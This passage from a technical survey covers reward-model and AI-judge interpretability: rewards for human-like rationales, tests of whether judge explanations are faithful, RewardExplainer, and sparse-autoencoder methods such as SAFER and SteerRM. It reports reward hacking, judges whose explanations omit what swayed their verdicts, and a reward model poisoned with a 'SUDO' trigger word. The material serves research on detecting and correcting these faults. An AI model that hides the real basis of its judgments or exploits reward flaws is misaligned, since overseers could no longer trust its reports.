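Here $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people made three points about the rice answers: two weeks is unsafe, three or four days is right, and the advice to cool the rice quickly is useful. A model lists five reasons. The second is that two weeks is dangerous, the fourth is that the cooling advice is good, and the other three concern tone and detail. The average precision is $(1/2 + 2/4)/3$, or 0.33. If the two matching reasons had come first, the score would have been $(1 + 1)/3$, or 0.67.

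The training reward multiplies this number by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

The team trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on this reward and, for comparison, on the verdict alone. JudgeBench, the second benchmark in the table, tests difficult judgments about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Model and training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
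|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on the verdict alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on the combined reward raised it to 0.37. DeepSeek-R1 sorted the reasons by type of flaw. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent under the verdict-only reward and fell to nearly zero under the combined one. On creative writing, however, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25.

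The team also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A network can evidently learn to write the reasons people give without using them to decide, so agreement between its reasons and people's doesn't by itself show that those reasons caused the verdict.

They also used each of the 30-billion-parameter versions to train a policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge model compares responses, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69.1 percent and the one trained with the verdict-only reward scored 62.0 percent. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2 and 19.1 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

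### Extending a few human critiques to more data

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, and collecting them is expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, therefore trains an additional network, MetaRM. On examples with human critiques, the judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique's core arguments are similar enough to the human ones, and 0 for a wrong verdict. MetaRM learns to predict this reward from the prompt, the responses and the judge's critique, then supplies the reward for examples that have only a preference label. MetaRM keeps learning as the judge changes, but it is another scalar model, so it outputs a single number with no readable explanation.

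Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace that number with a list of points. They combined 12,000 preference pairs that have human critiques with 48,000 that have only labels. One trained model reads the prompt and both responses and writes one to five points that a sound critique should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique scores

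$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two of three points and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it gets the third point wrong instead, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A correct verdict receives a reward of $1 + 0.5q$, where $q$ is the critique's score, so these two critiques would receive 1.4 and 1.33 if their verdicts were correct. When all eight sampled judgments of a pair reach the wrong verdict, the judge revises one of them using the marked points as a guide, but without being told which response people preferred. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed judgment in training.

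To evaluate the finished judge, the team compares its critique directly with the human one. If $M$ is the total matching score, $a$ the number of claims the judge made and $h$ the number of human points,

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

The rice judgment above has two matches, five claims and three human points, so its $F_1$ is $2 \times 2/(5+3) = 0.5$. Its rationale consistency is 2/3, because claims that match nothing don't affect that measure. If the judge padded its critique to ten claims, its $F_1$ would drop to 4/13, or 0.31. Penalizing unmatched claims is also useful in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of human points covered tends to cause reward hacking.

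Li and colleagues also trained judges with the two earlier methods. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, neither earlier method did much better than rewarding the verdict alone. This is weaker evidence against rationale consistency than it seems, because that method can use only pairs with human critiques, and it roughly matched verdict-only training with a fifth of the data. The models were also smaller than those in the original experiment, so the results do not contradict each other. But they make it doubtful that any reward for human-like reasons will improve verdicts.

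EnGRICH's critiques also became more like human ones. With the Gemma model, 17 percent of correct verdicts had an unreliable critique, compared with 26 percent when the team removed the reward for matching points. The average $F_1$ was still only 0.19. Policies trained for 100 steps on each Gemma judge show a similar pattern to the benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, EnGRICH's policy improved from 84.8 to 87.1 percent, while the policies trained on the other three judges ended slightly below where they started.

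All these projects rely on language models to grade reasons, and these graders make mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that they systematically overrate how complete reasoning is when steps are missing. Graders are much more accurate when they have a human critique for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 49 critiques that people had labeled as correct or flawed. It agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time when asked directly, and 92 percent of the time when it compared core arguments with the human critique.

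### Influences that judges do not mention

Researchers can test whether a written reason caused a verdict by changing something that should be irrelevant. If the verdict changes and the explanation doesn't mention the change, the explanation has left out a cause. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six language models acting as judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They attached invented labels to the responses in 100 pairs of factual explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. For example, some labels dated a response to 1950 or 2025, and others described its author as educated or uneducated.

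Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped and the responses unchanged. For example, a judge that chose the first response in 65 of 100 pairs when it was labeled new, and in 35 when it was labeled old, would have a verdict shift of 30 points. The team also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label.

| Label | Responses | Judge | Verdict shift | Explanations that mention the label |
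|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Factual | GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| Date | Factual | Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% |
| Date | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Education | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 points | 13% |
| Ethnicity | Factual | Qwen3-235B | 3 points | 46% |

Across all judges and labels, the average shift was about 18 points for factual answers, where explanations mentioned the label in 10 percent of cases, and 23 points for stories, where they mentioned it in 2 percent. The last row of the table shows the opposite error, in which Qwen3-235B's explanations often mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity although swapping that label barely changed its choices. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned them.

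Two other studies had similar findings. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used the same two measures and found that labels for date and source shifted verdicts without appearing in the explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges of summaries frequently rationalized when researchers changed the labels. Two countermeasures, including a more structured reasoning prompt, reduced the problem. The study covers only summarization and gives no confidence intervals.

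There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to reward models. The judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment were general-purpose models, most of them well behind those of late 2026, and 100 pairs per dataset is a small sample. The rate of mention also covers all verdicts, including those that the label did not affect, so a judge whose choices shift by 32 points could report its reasons accurately without mentioning the date every time. Qwen3-235B's rate of 57 percent may therefore be adequate disclosure, but a rate of zero alongside a shift of 71 points is not.

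The order of the output matters more. Each judge was instructed to state its choice before briefly explaining it, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their analysis before the verdict, so the analysis could influence it. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation can omit a large influence on the choice, but it did not measure how often this happens in reward models that reason first.

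### RewardExplainer: testing an explanation by editing the response

An ordinary scalar reward model gives no reasons for its scores, but another model can propose some. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to do this. The explainer is given a prompt, two responses and the reward model's preference between them. It then proposes reasons specific enough to test, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context".

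To test an explanation, a language model adds the proposed quality to the lower-scored response, changing as little else as possible, which should raise the score. It then removes the quality from the higher-scored response, which should lower that response's score. The explanation passes fully if the score moves as predicted both times.

In one example, the reward model scored two responses to the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is $v = -1$. One response worked through several steps to reach 24 and scored 4.8, while the other gave only the answer 4 and scored 2.4. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Both answers are wrong, so this is direct evidence that the reward model gives credit for appearing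 to work through a problem.

The explainer first learned to imitate about 4,800 sets of explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposed explanations for another 4,000 pairs. The team ran the two-part test on these and trained the explainer with DPO to favor the explanations that passed over those that failed. The table gives results for three reward models on 300 new pairs. A four-billion-parameter explainer proposed three reasons for each pair.

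| Reward model | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both | Both, GPT-4o's explanations | Identifies the higher-scored response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 65% | 59% | 48% | 36% | 92% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 59% | 52% | 41% | 35% | 86% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 56% | 53% | 43% | 38% | 87% |

Full success ranged from 38 to 48 percent across the explainers, compared with 19 to 23 percent for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

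The results in the last column look much more impressive, but they don't come from a causal test. A judge model reads an explanation and both responses, then picks the response that fits the explanation better. An explanation can pass by describing any real difference between the responses, whether or not it affects the reward model's score. For FsfairX, the judge picked the higher-scored response for 92 percent of the explanations, but only 48 percent passed both edits. At least 43 percent therefore let the judge identify the higher-scored response but failed at least one edit. Some of these failures may come from poor edits, but the gap is a reason not to accept an explanation just because it fits.

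Even the two-part test is lenient, because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would still pass both parts. An edit can also change more than it is supposed to. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored response suggested in passing that they have wings. To make the response more direct, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The added sentence also made the response more accurate, so we can't tell which improvement raised the score.

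### Six suspected biases and a retraining experiment

The team next used the explainer to look for faults in RM-Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 pairs and kept an explanation only if it passed both edits and the reward model's ranking of the pair differed from the human ranking. GPT-5.5 grouped the remaining explanations into six suspected biases. The table illustrates them with invented variations on "Cooked rice keeps for three or four days."

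| Suspected bias | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Padding | Cooked rice keeps for three or four days. In other words, you have three to four days to eat it. |
| Polished style | Cooked rice may be refrigerated for a period of three to four days. |
| Repeating the user's context | Since you have leftover rice and want to know how long it lasts, it keeps for three or four days. |
| Broadening the scope | Cooked rice keeps for three or four days, and similar questions arise with pasta and beans. |
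| Assertive wording | You must eat cooked rice within three or four days. |
| Precise statements of uncertainty | Cooked rice keeps for three or four days, with about 85 percent confidence. |

These remain suspicions because they come from so few pairs and because some of the qualities can be useful. For example, a justified statement of uncertainty improves an answer.

To correct the biases, the team had GPT-4o insert one of the biases into the rejected response of each preference pair. They kept a pair only if a second check found the preferred response still better in substance. They then trained RM-Mistral-7B on 775 of these pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones. They repeated the procedure for the other two reward models, and trained a control version of each on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test the models' resistance to superficial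 qualities, while JudgeBench tests whether they keep their general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
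| Skywork-Reward-V2 | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The targeted pairs helped FsfairX and RM-Mistral most, and general ability changed little. But ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three models. The targeted pairs' benefit is clearer on JudgeBiasBench, where they produced most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

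It is less certain that the retraining removed the biases the explainer found. Several of the six biases concern style, but the targeted pairs never did better than ordinary ones in RewardHackBench's style category. A more direct check would repeat the edits on the retrained model and see whether padding still raises the scores it gives. He and colleagues evaluated the retrained models only on fixed benchmarks, so nobody knows whether a policy would find new ways to exploit the models.

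### What each test can establish

A model that scores well on agreement can name considerations that people find relevant, which makes its verdicts easier to check. But a model could still decide on other grounds, even if it scores well on agreement or was trained on it.

A counterfactual test can show that a change moved a score, as long as the edit changed nothing else that affects the score. But it covers only changes that someone thought to make. Marioriyad and colleagues found the effect of dates because they chose to add dates, and RewardExplainer can test only differences that a language model can detect, describe and edit. A reward model that passes every test may still depend on a feature that nobody has tested.

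Researchers could combine the approaches by testing a generative reward model's own reasons. If the model writes that the advice about cooling decided its verdict, they could delete that advice and run the judgment again. They could also alter the written analysis halfway through and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. Wang, Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not report such tests for the judges they trained on human critiques. These tests would check the reasons a model gives but would not reveal an influence that the model leaves out and nobody suspects. To find such influences, researchers can look for candidates among the network's internal features and test them by ablation.

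## Sparse autoencoders on finished reward models: from a 2024 experiment to SteerRM

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for influences on a reward model's scores that nobody thought to test, even if someone else trained the model. In 2024 they mostly found curiosities this way, but by 2026 they were using the method to clean training data and reduce biases in scores.

### Riggs and Brinkmann's experiment

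Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on six layers of a reward model (also called a preference model), with about 32,000 features per layer. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the reward model had only seven billion parameters and was based on GPT-J, a language model from 2021. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had earlier applied autoencoders to even smaller language models after RLHF, but reported that they could not get a clear picture of the reward those models had learned.

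Most of the 32,000 features in a layer have little effect on the score, so Riggs had to find the few that matter. The search used a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, from which Riggs took the 2,000 pairs whose scores differed most. Ablating every feature in turn would have been expensive, so Riggs began with attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all the ablations at once. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and the response's score is $r$, ablating the feature changes the score by approximately

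$$\Delta r_i \approx -z_i \, \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}$$

The derivative measures how fast the score changes with the activation. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes it for every feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the score falls by 0.6 for each unit of activation. The formula predicts that ablating the feature will raise the score by 1.2. This would be exact only if the score changed in a straight line, so Riggs averaged the derivative over four steps. Riggs then actually ablated the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000.

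One of these features was active on the phrase "I don't know". Ablating it raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged, because the feature was not active there. The reward model had been penalizing an admission of ignorance in a response that people liked. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for pieces of web addresses, such as the "://" after "https".

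Some features raised the score for no good reason. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score a lot. Conceding that the user was right and the assistant was wrong had the same effect, and it also raised scores on questions about Mark Twain, the blue whale and the number of planets. A policy trained on these scores could learn to concede even when it was correct.

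The ablated features rarely accounted for the whole effect. Ablating three features connected with conceding lowered the inflated score, but not to its original level. For repeated text, ablating one feature left a clear gap between the scores, and a second feature, active on punctuation after the repetition, accounted for much of the rest. The autoencoder had apparently split one influence across several features, so someone who finds one can't assume it is the only one. Riggs also found features for film titles and famous names that seemed important, but could not use them to change scores by editing the text.

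The post lists other limits. The test prompts were all shorter than 100 tokens, and the 2,000 most extreme pairs may not be typical. Features in the later layers were harder to interpret, and the autoencoders reconstructed those layers less well. The method assumes that a layer's states are sums of a few features, and Riggs suggested that this may not hold in the later layers. Many features looked sensible, such as those for grammar and staying on topic, but the post concentrates on faults, so it doesn't show how much of the typical score came from the faults.

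### Would reading examples have been enough?

One reader of the post asked whether the autoencoder had been necessary, and whether its features could do better than the method people at AI companies already use. They look at high-scoring responses, notice something suspicious, such as length or a "thank you", and add it to other responses to see whether the score rises. They had found strong biases this way, including the preference for long answers.

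Riggs conceded that the current version would probably do poorly at searching a large dataset for faults without a hypothesis, because it had missed some important features. But Riggs thought features could help someone investigate why a particular response had a suspiciously high score. Attribution patching would list the features responsible, which might suggest an explanation the person had not considered. Features could also make edits to responses more reliable as tests. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length might also delete a full stop, and a list of active features would show that the edit had changed both length and punctuation.

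Another reader counted phrases in the training data. In 940 pairs, "https://" appeared only in the rejected response, and in 199 only in the preferred one. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The reward model's penalty for web addresses therefore matches a pattern that anyone could have found by counting, although the reader knew what to count because of the features. A rule against web addresses would be wrong in about one in six of the pairs where only one response contained one, because people preferred that response.

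A fair test would involve planting known biases in a reward model and having two groups look for them, one given only scored examples and the other given both the examples and the features. The later autoencoder studies did not run such a test, though one of them, SAFER, made a related comparison.

### SAFER: using features to choose training data

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to find the training examples that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with one billion and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the internal states three quarters of the way through each model.

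To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets $200/500$, or 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5. The team kept the 32 features that received a 5.

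Some labels seem to contradict the features' scores. The top-ranked feature scored 0.59, so it was more active in preferred responses, which in these data are usually the safer ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful subject. Another feature counted as a sign of unsafe behavior, although its label described avoiding harm and promoting respect. One response that activated it refused to explain how to backstab an enemy in the video game *Dark Souls*. This feature may have detected needless refusals, which the annotators also disliked.

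With the 32 features chosen, the team scored each preference pair:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|}$$

Here $\Phi$ adds the activations of features associated with safe responses and subtracts those of features associated with unsafe ones, and $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. A high score means the preferred response looks much safer than the rejected one.

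Shi and colleagues tested the scores by reversing the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, training new reward models on the altered data and measuring their accuracy on RewardBench's safety and chat questions. For comparison, they also reversed the labels of pairs chosen at random, by the original reward model's own scores, or by ratings from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives results for the smaller model with 5 percent of labels reversed.

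| How the team chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the reward model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The features picked out pairs that matter mainly for safety. Reversing only 0.5 percent of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1 percent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the same method.

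Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. When the team discarded the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest safety scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy rose from 92.3 to 94.2 percent and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5 percent. Discarding the same share at random gave 93.0 and 94.3 percent. For the smaller model, randomly discarding different amounts gave between 91.2 and 93.0 percent, so chance could account for part of the improvement.

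In the GPT-4o-mini row, a language model read the pairs directly, which is the closest any of these studies came to comparing features with reading. Its choices did almost no damage to safety. This result favors the features, but GPT-4o-mini is a weak reader by the standards of late 2026. It was also ranking training pairs, whereas the objection to Riggs and Brinkmann was about finding unknown faults in a reward model.

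Most of this evidence is about the data. It shows that the features predict what a new reward model will learn, but not that they caused the original model's scores. Shi and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of causation, in which they multiplied the activation of one feature, associated with refusing harmful requests, by five. This raised scores by an average of 1.04 for 20 preferred responses about safety and 0.02 for 20 ordinary chat responses.

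### SteerRM: switching off ten formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to change the scores of existing reward models without any training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a new reward model on sparse features. SteerRM mainly targets reward models' preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

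The team first had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then remove the markup while keeping every word. Filtering left 500 pairs that differed only in formatting, split equally among programming, mathematics, reasoning and general chat. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, with 131,072 features per layer. All six reward models in the main experiment descend from Llama-3.1-8B, so the team could use these autoencoders unchanged.

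For each pair and each feature, they averaged the activation over the tokens of the text and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. A useful feature should show a large difference (strength) that varies little from pair to pair (stability). With $\bar\mu_j$ for the mean difference of feature $j$ and $\bar\sigma_j$ for its variance, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score is

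$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5, and another has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. Ignoring $\epsilon$, they score 1.6 and 6, so the weaker but steadier feature ranks higher. The team selected the ten highest-scoring features across all the layers they searched. Whenever the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets these features to zero and passes the autoencoder's reconstruction on to the next layer.

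The search covered only layers 0 to 9 of the network's 32. Beyond layer 9, the reconstructions became much worse and the scores computed from them varied erratically. Sun and colleagues attribute this to reward-model training, which changes the later layers most, so an autoencoder trained on the base model no longer fits them. Riggs and Brinkmann also had trouble with later layers, even though they trained their autoencoders on the reward model itself. But SAFER found useful features three quarters of the way through its networks.

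The early layers may be enough for formatting, since most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. One feature in layer 3 was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, in passages about both home sales and company news. An automatic label described it as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Someone who read only that label might have taken the feature for a sign of good content and left it switched on.

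The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after switching off the ten features. The wrong response has the more attractive style in hard comparisons, while the correct response has it in easy ones.

| Reward model | Hard | Easy | Average of all splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 47.3 → 56.5 | 88.9 → 83.9 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 47.5 → 54.9 | 87.8 → 81.1 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 53.7 → 61.0 | 83.9 → 78.3 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
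| RewardBench 2 model, from base Llama | 51.0 → 54.4 | 85.5 → 81.3 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2 model, from instruction-tuned Llama | 43.8 → 50.1 | 90.7 → 87.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 7.3 points on average, and accuracy on easy ones fell by 5.1. Both changes are expected when a reward model relies less on formatting, which had been helping it with the easy comparisons. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds, but the gap between them shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so most of the effect of style remained. Some of the remaining effect is probably due to length, which the ten features do not address. QRM and URM also had large gaps, although both compute their scores from named attributes.

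Sun and colleagues compared this with a simpler edit, which subtracts the average difference between the internal states for Markdown and plain text at each layer. Average accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent. With Skywork-Reward, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent on hard comparisons but fell to 20.8 percent on easy ones, so the edit reversed the bias instead of removing it. The team concludes that debiasing requires sparse features, but they report results only for subtraction at full strength, and a weaker subtraction might have worked better.

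The paper also omits a control for the effect of the autoencoder itself. Passing a state through it changes the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer, even when every feature stays on. RM-Bench results for reconstruction alone would separate this effect from that of ablating the ten features. Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of features matters. When the team selected features from 50 pairs, only three of the usual ten reappeared, and accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 0.8 points instead of 9.2.

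The same features can play different roles in different reward models. When the team switched off in Tulu 3 the ten features they had found in Skywork-Reward, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9 to 62.3 percent, but accuracy on easy ones fell from 91.9 to 54.2 percent and the average fell by 6.5 points. These features may also help Tulu 3 score clarity or structure. A developer therefore needs to retest a list of bad features before using it on another reward model.

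In a smaller experiment on politeness, the team added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and programming comparisons. Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 61.0 percent, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0. All these tests use fixed responses. A policy trained on the edited scores might exploit another bias instead, a risk that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines.

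### Features that make preferences unstable

SteerRM starts with a bias that researchers already suspect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a paper on the program of the machine-learning conference ICML, instead starts with cases in which a reward model changes its mind after an edit that should not matter. It uses three kinds of edit:

- GPT-4o rewords the parts of each response that affect the score most, and repeats this up to 15 times until the preference flips.
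- A program adds a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one.
- A program puts the word "SUDO" in the prompt. This works on a reward model whose training data someone had poisoned so that the word would reverse its preferences.

Skywork-Reward-V2 led RewardBench 2 in 2025, but rewording flipped 41 percent of its preferences on harmlessness comparisons it had judged correctly, and added phrases flipped 36 percent. The trigger word flipped 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's preferences.

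The study calls a feature unstable if its usual difference between the two responses changes a lot after the edit. Let $d_j$ be the absolute difference in the activation of feature $j$ between the preferred and the rejected response, and $\tilde d_j$ the same difference after the edit. The feature is unstable if

$$\left| \mathbb{E}\big[ d_j - \tilde d_j \big] \right| > E$$

for some chosen threshold $E$. If a feature differs by 0.1 between the original responses and by 0.9 after someone adds the warning and the endorsement, it probably responds to those phrases. This definition depends on the edits being harmless, and the study does not report asking people whether their preferences stayed the same. Rewording usually leaves the meaning intact, but a warning that an answer is misleading could reasonably make a reader trust it less.

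Flipped preferences were much easier to detect from the autoencoder's features than from the reward model's raw internal states. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a small classifier using the features correctly identified 94.6 percent of reworded and original pairs, while one using the raw states got 50.9 percent, about the same as guessing. The comparison is slightly uneven because the autoencoder processes each token before the activations are averaged, while averaging the raw states may already have removed some of the evidence. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the feature-based classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 percent, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's style.

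To restore the original preferences, the researchers chose the 200 features whose activations rose most after the edits and suppressed them almost completely. This selection differs from the definition above because a reward model scores one response at a time and can't compare a pair. They also tried a learned correction, which adds a weighted sum of all the features to the reward model's score, with weights trained to restore flipped preferences without changing other scores. The table shows the share of flipped preferences that each method restored in the poisoned reward model.

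| Method | Rewording | Added phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing 200 random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Suppressing 200 selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Learned correction | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |

The first row compares the selected features with random ones, a kind of control that SteerRM lacks. Suppressing the selected features removed almost all of the trigger word's effect, and suppressing random features did not, which is strong evidence that the selected features carried the effect. For rewording, the selected features did no better than random ones, perhaps because many small changes in wording affect too many features for a list of 200 to capture.

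Suppression can also do harm. In Skywork-Reward-V2 it restored 25 to 30 percent of the flipped preferences, but it also made the model get 14 to 16 percent of the original, unedited comparisons wrong, all of which it had previously judged correctly. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 87 to about 81 percent, and a smaller Skywork model's fell from 83 to below 60 percent. The learned correction was safer and left Skywork-Reward-V2's RewardBench 2 accuracy almost unchanged. But it is harder to inspect, because it puts a weight on each of 16,384 features, which the study does not label. A person can see which words in a response activated the important features, and those words included the trigger and the added phrases.

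### Finding and removing biases without autoencoders

Two other 2026 studies cast doubt on the claim that debiasing requires sparse features. In one of them, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) worked with the network's individual neurons. They measured each response's length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, and use of exclamation marks and bold text. They then found the neurons whose activations correlated most with each property and fixed those activations at their median values, so that they no longer varied between responses. They needed to do this for fewer than 2 percent of neurons. Most of these were in early layers, which supports SteerRM's finding about where formatting features are.

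They also tested a much cruder method, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character in the response. Both studies tested a two-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma, though not the same version. The table shows how each edit changed accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points.

| Edit | Hard | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | +5.7 | −4.3 | +0.4 |
| Fixed neurons | +1.9 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
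| Length penalty | +5.6 | −2.7 | +1.0 |

A length penalty, which requires no access to the reward model's internals, did about as well as SteerRM on hard comparisons and lost less accuracy on easy ones. The two reward models started from different accuracies, so small differences between the rows mean little. A length penalty also lowers the score of a long answer even when the question needs one, whereas SteerRM removes some of the advantage of formatting without adjusting for length. Still, the result shows that a higher score on the hard split is not enough to justify using an autoencoder. The stronger argument for SteerRM is that people can see which ten features it switches off and check what activates them.

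In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear edit to a reward model's internal states reduced some biases without lowering the quality of its judgments, but other biases resisted such edits. In five strong reward models, they still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, a preference for the styles of particular language models, and sensitivity to answer order.

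Researchers have also found biases without looking inside the reward model, as He and colleagues did when they edited responses to find their six suspected biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied biases toward agreeing with the user, padding and vagueness, among others, and traced them to patterns in the training data. Across all the biases the paper tested, the reward model disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 percent of cases. The bias toward agreeing with the user resembles the concessions that Riggs and Brinkmann found through features, so reading features and editing responses can uncover at least some of the same faults. But these studies used different reward models, and none counted how many faults each approach missed.

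## SARM and reward-lens: reading a score as a sum of parts

Studies of finished reward models found features that affect a score, but none could list everything that went into it. Two other projects try to account for the whole score by writing it as a sum of named terms. SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model) is a reward model whose score is a sum over features. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that splits the scores of existing reward models into contributions from their layers. The sums are simple arithmetic, but it is harder to establish what each term means and whether it has the effect it appears to have.

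### How SARM computes a score

Zhang and colleagues build SARM in two stages. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using about 50 million passages of web text. The autoencoder sees only the internal state at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that capture the meaning of a passage rather than of single words. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the autoencoder has 65,536 features and keeps only the 192 most active for any text.

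Then they discard the upper half of the network, along with the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the internal state. They keep the encoder, which computes the features, and attach a reward head directly to it:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, z_i$$

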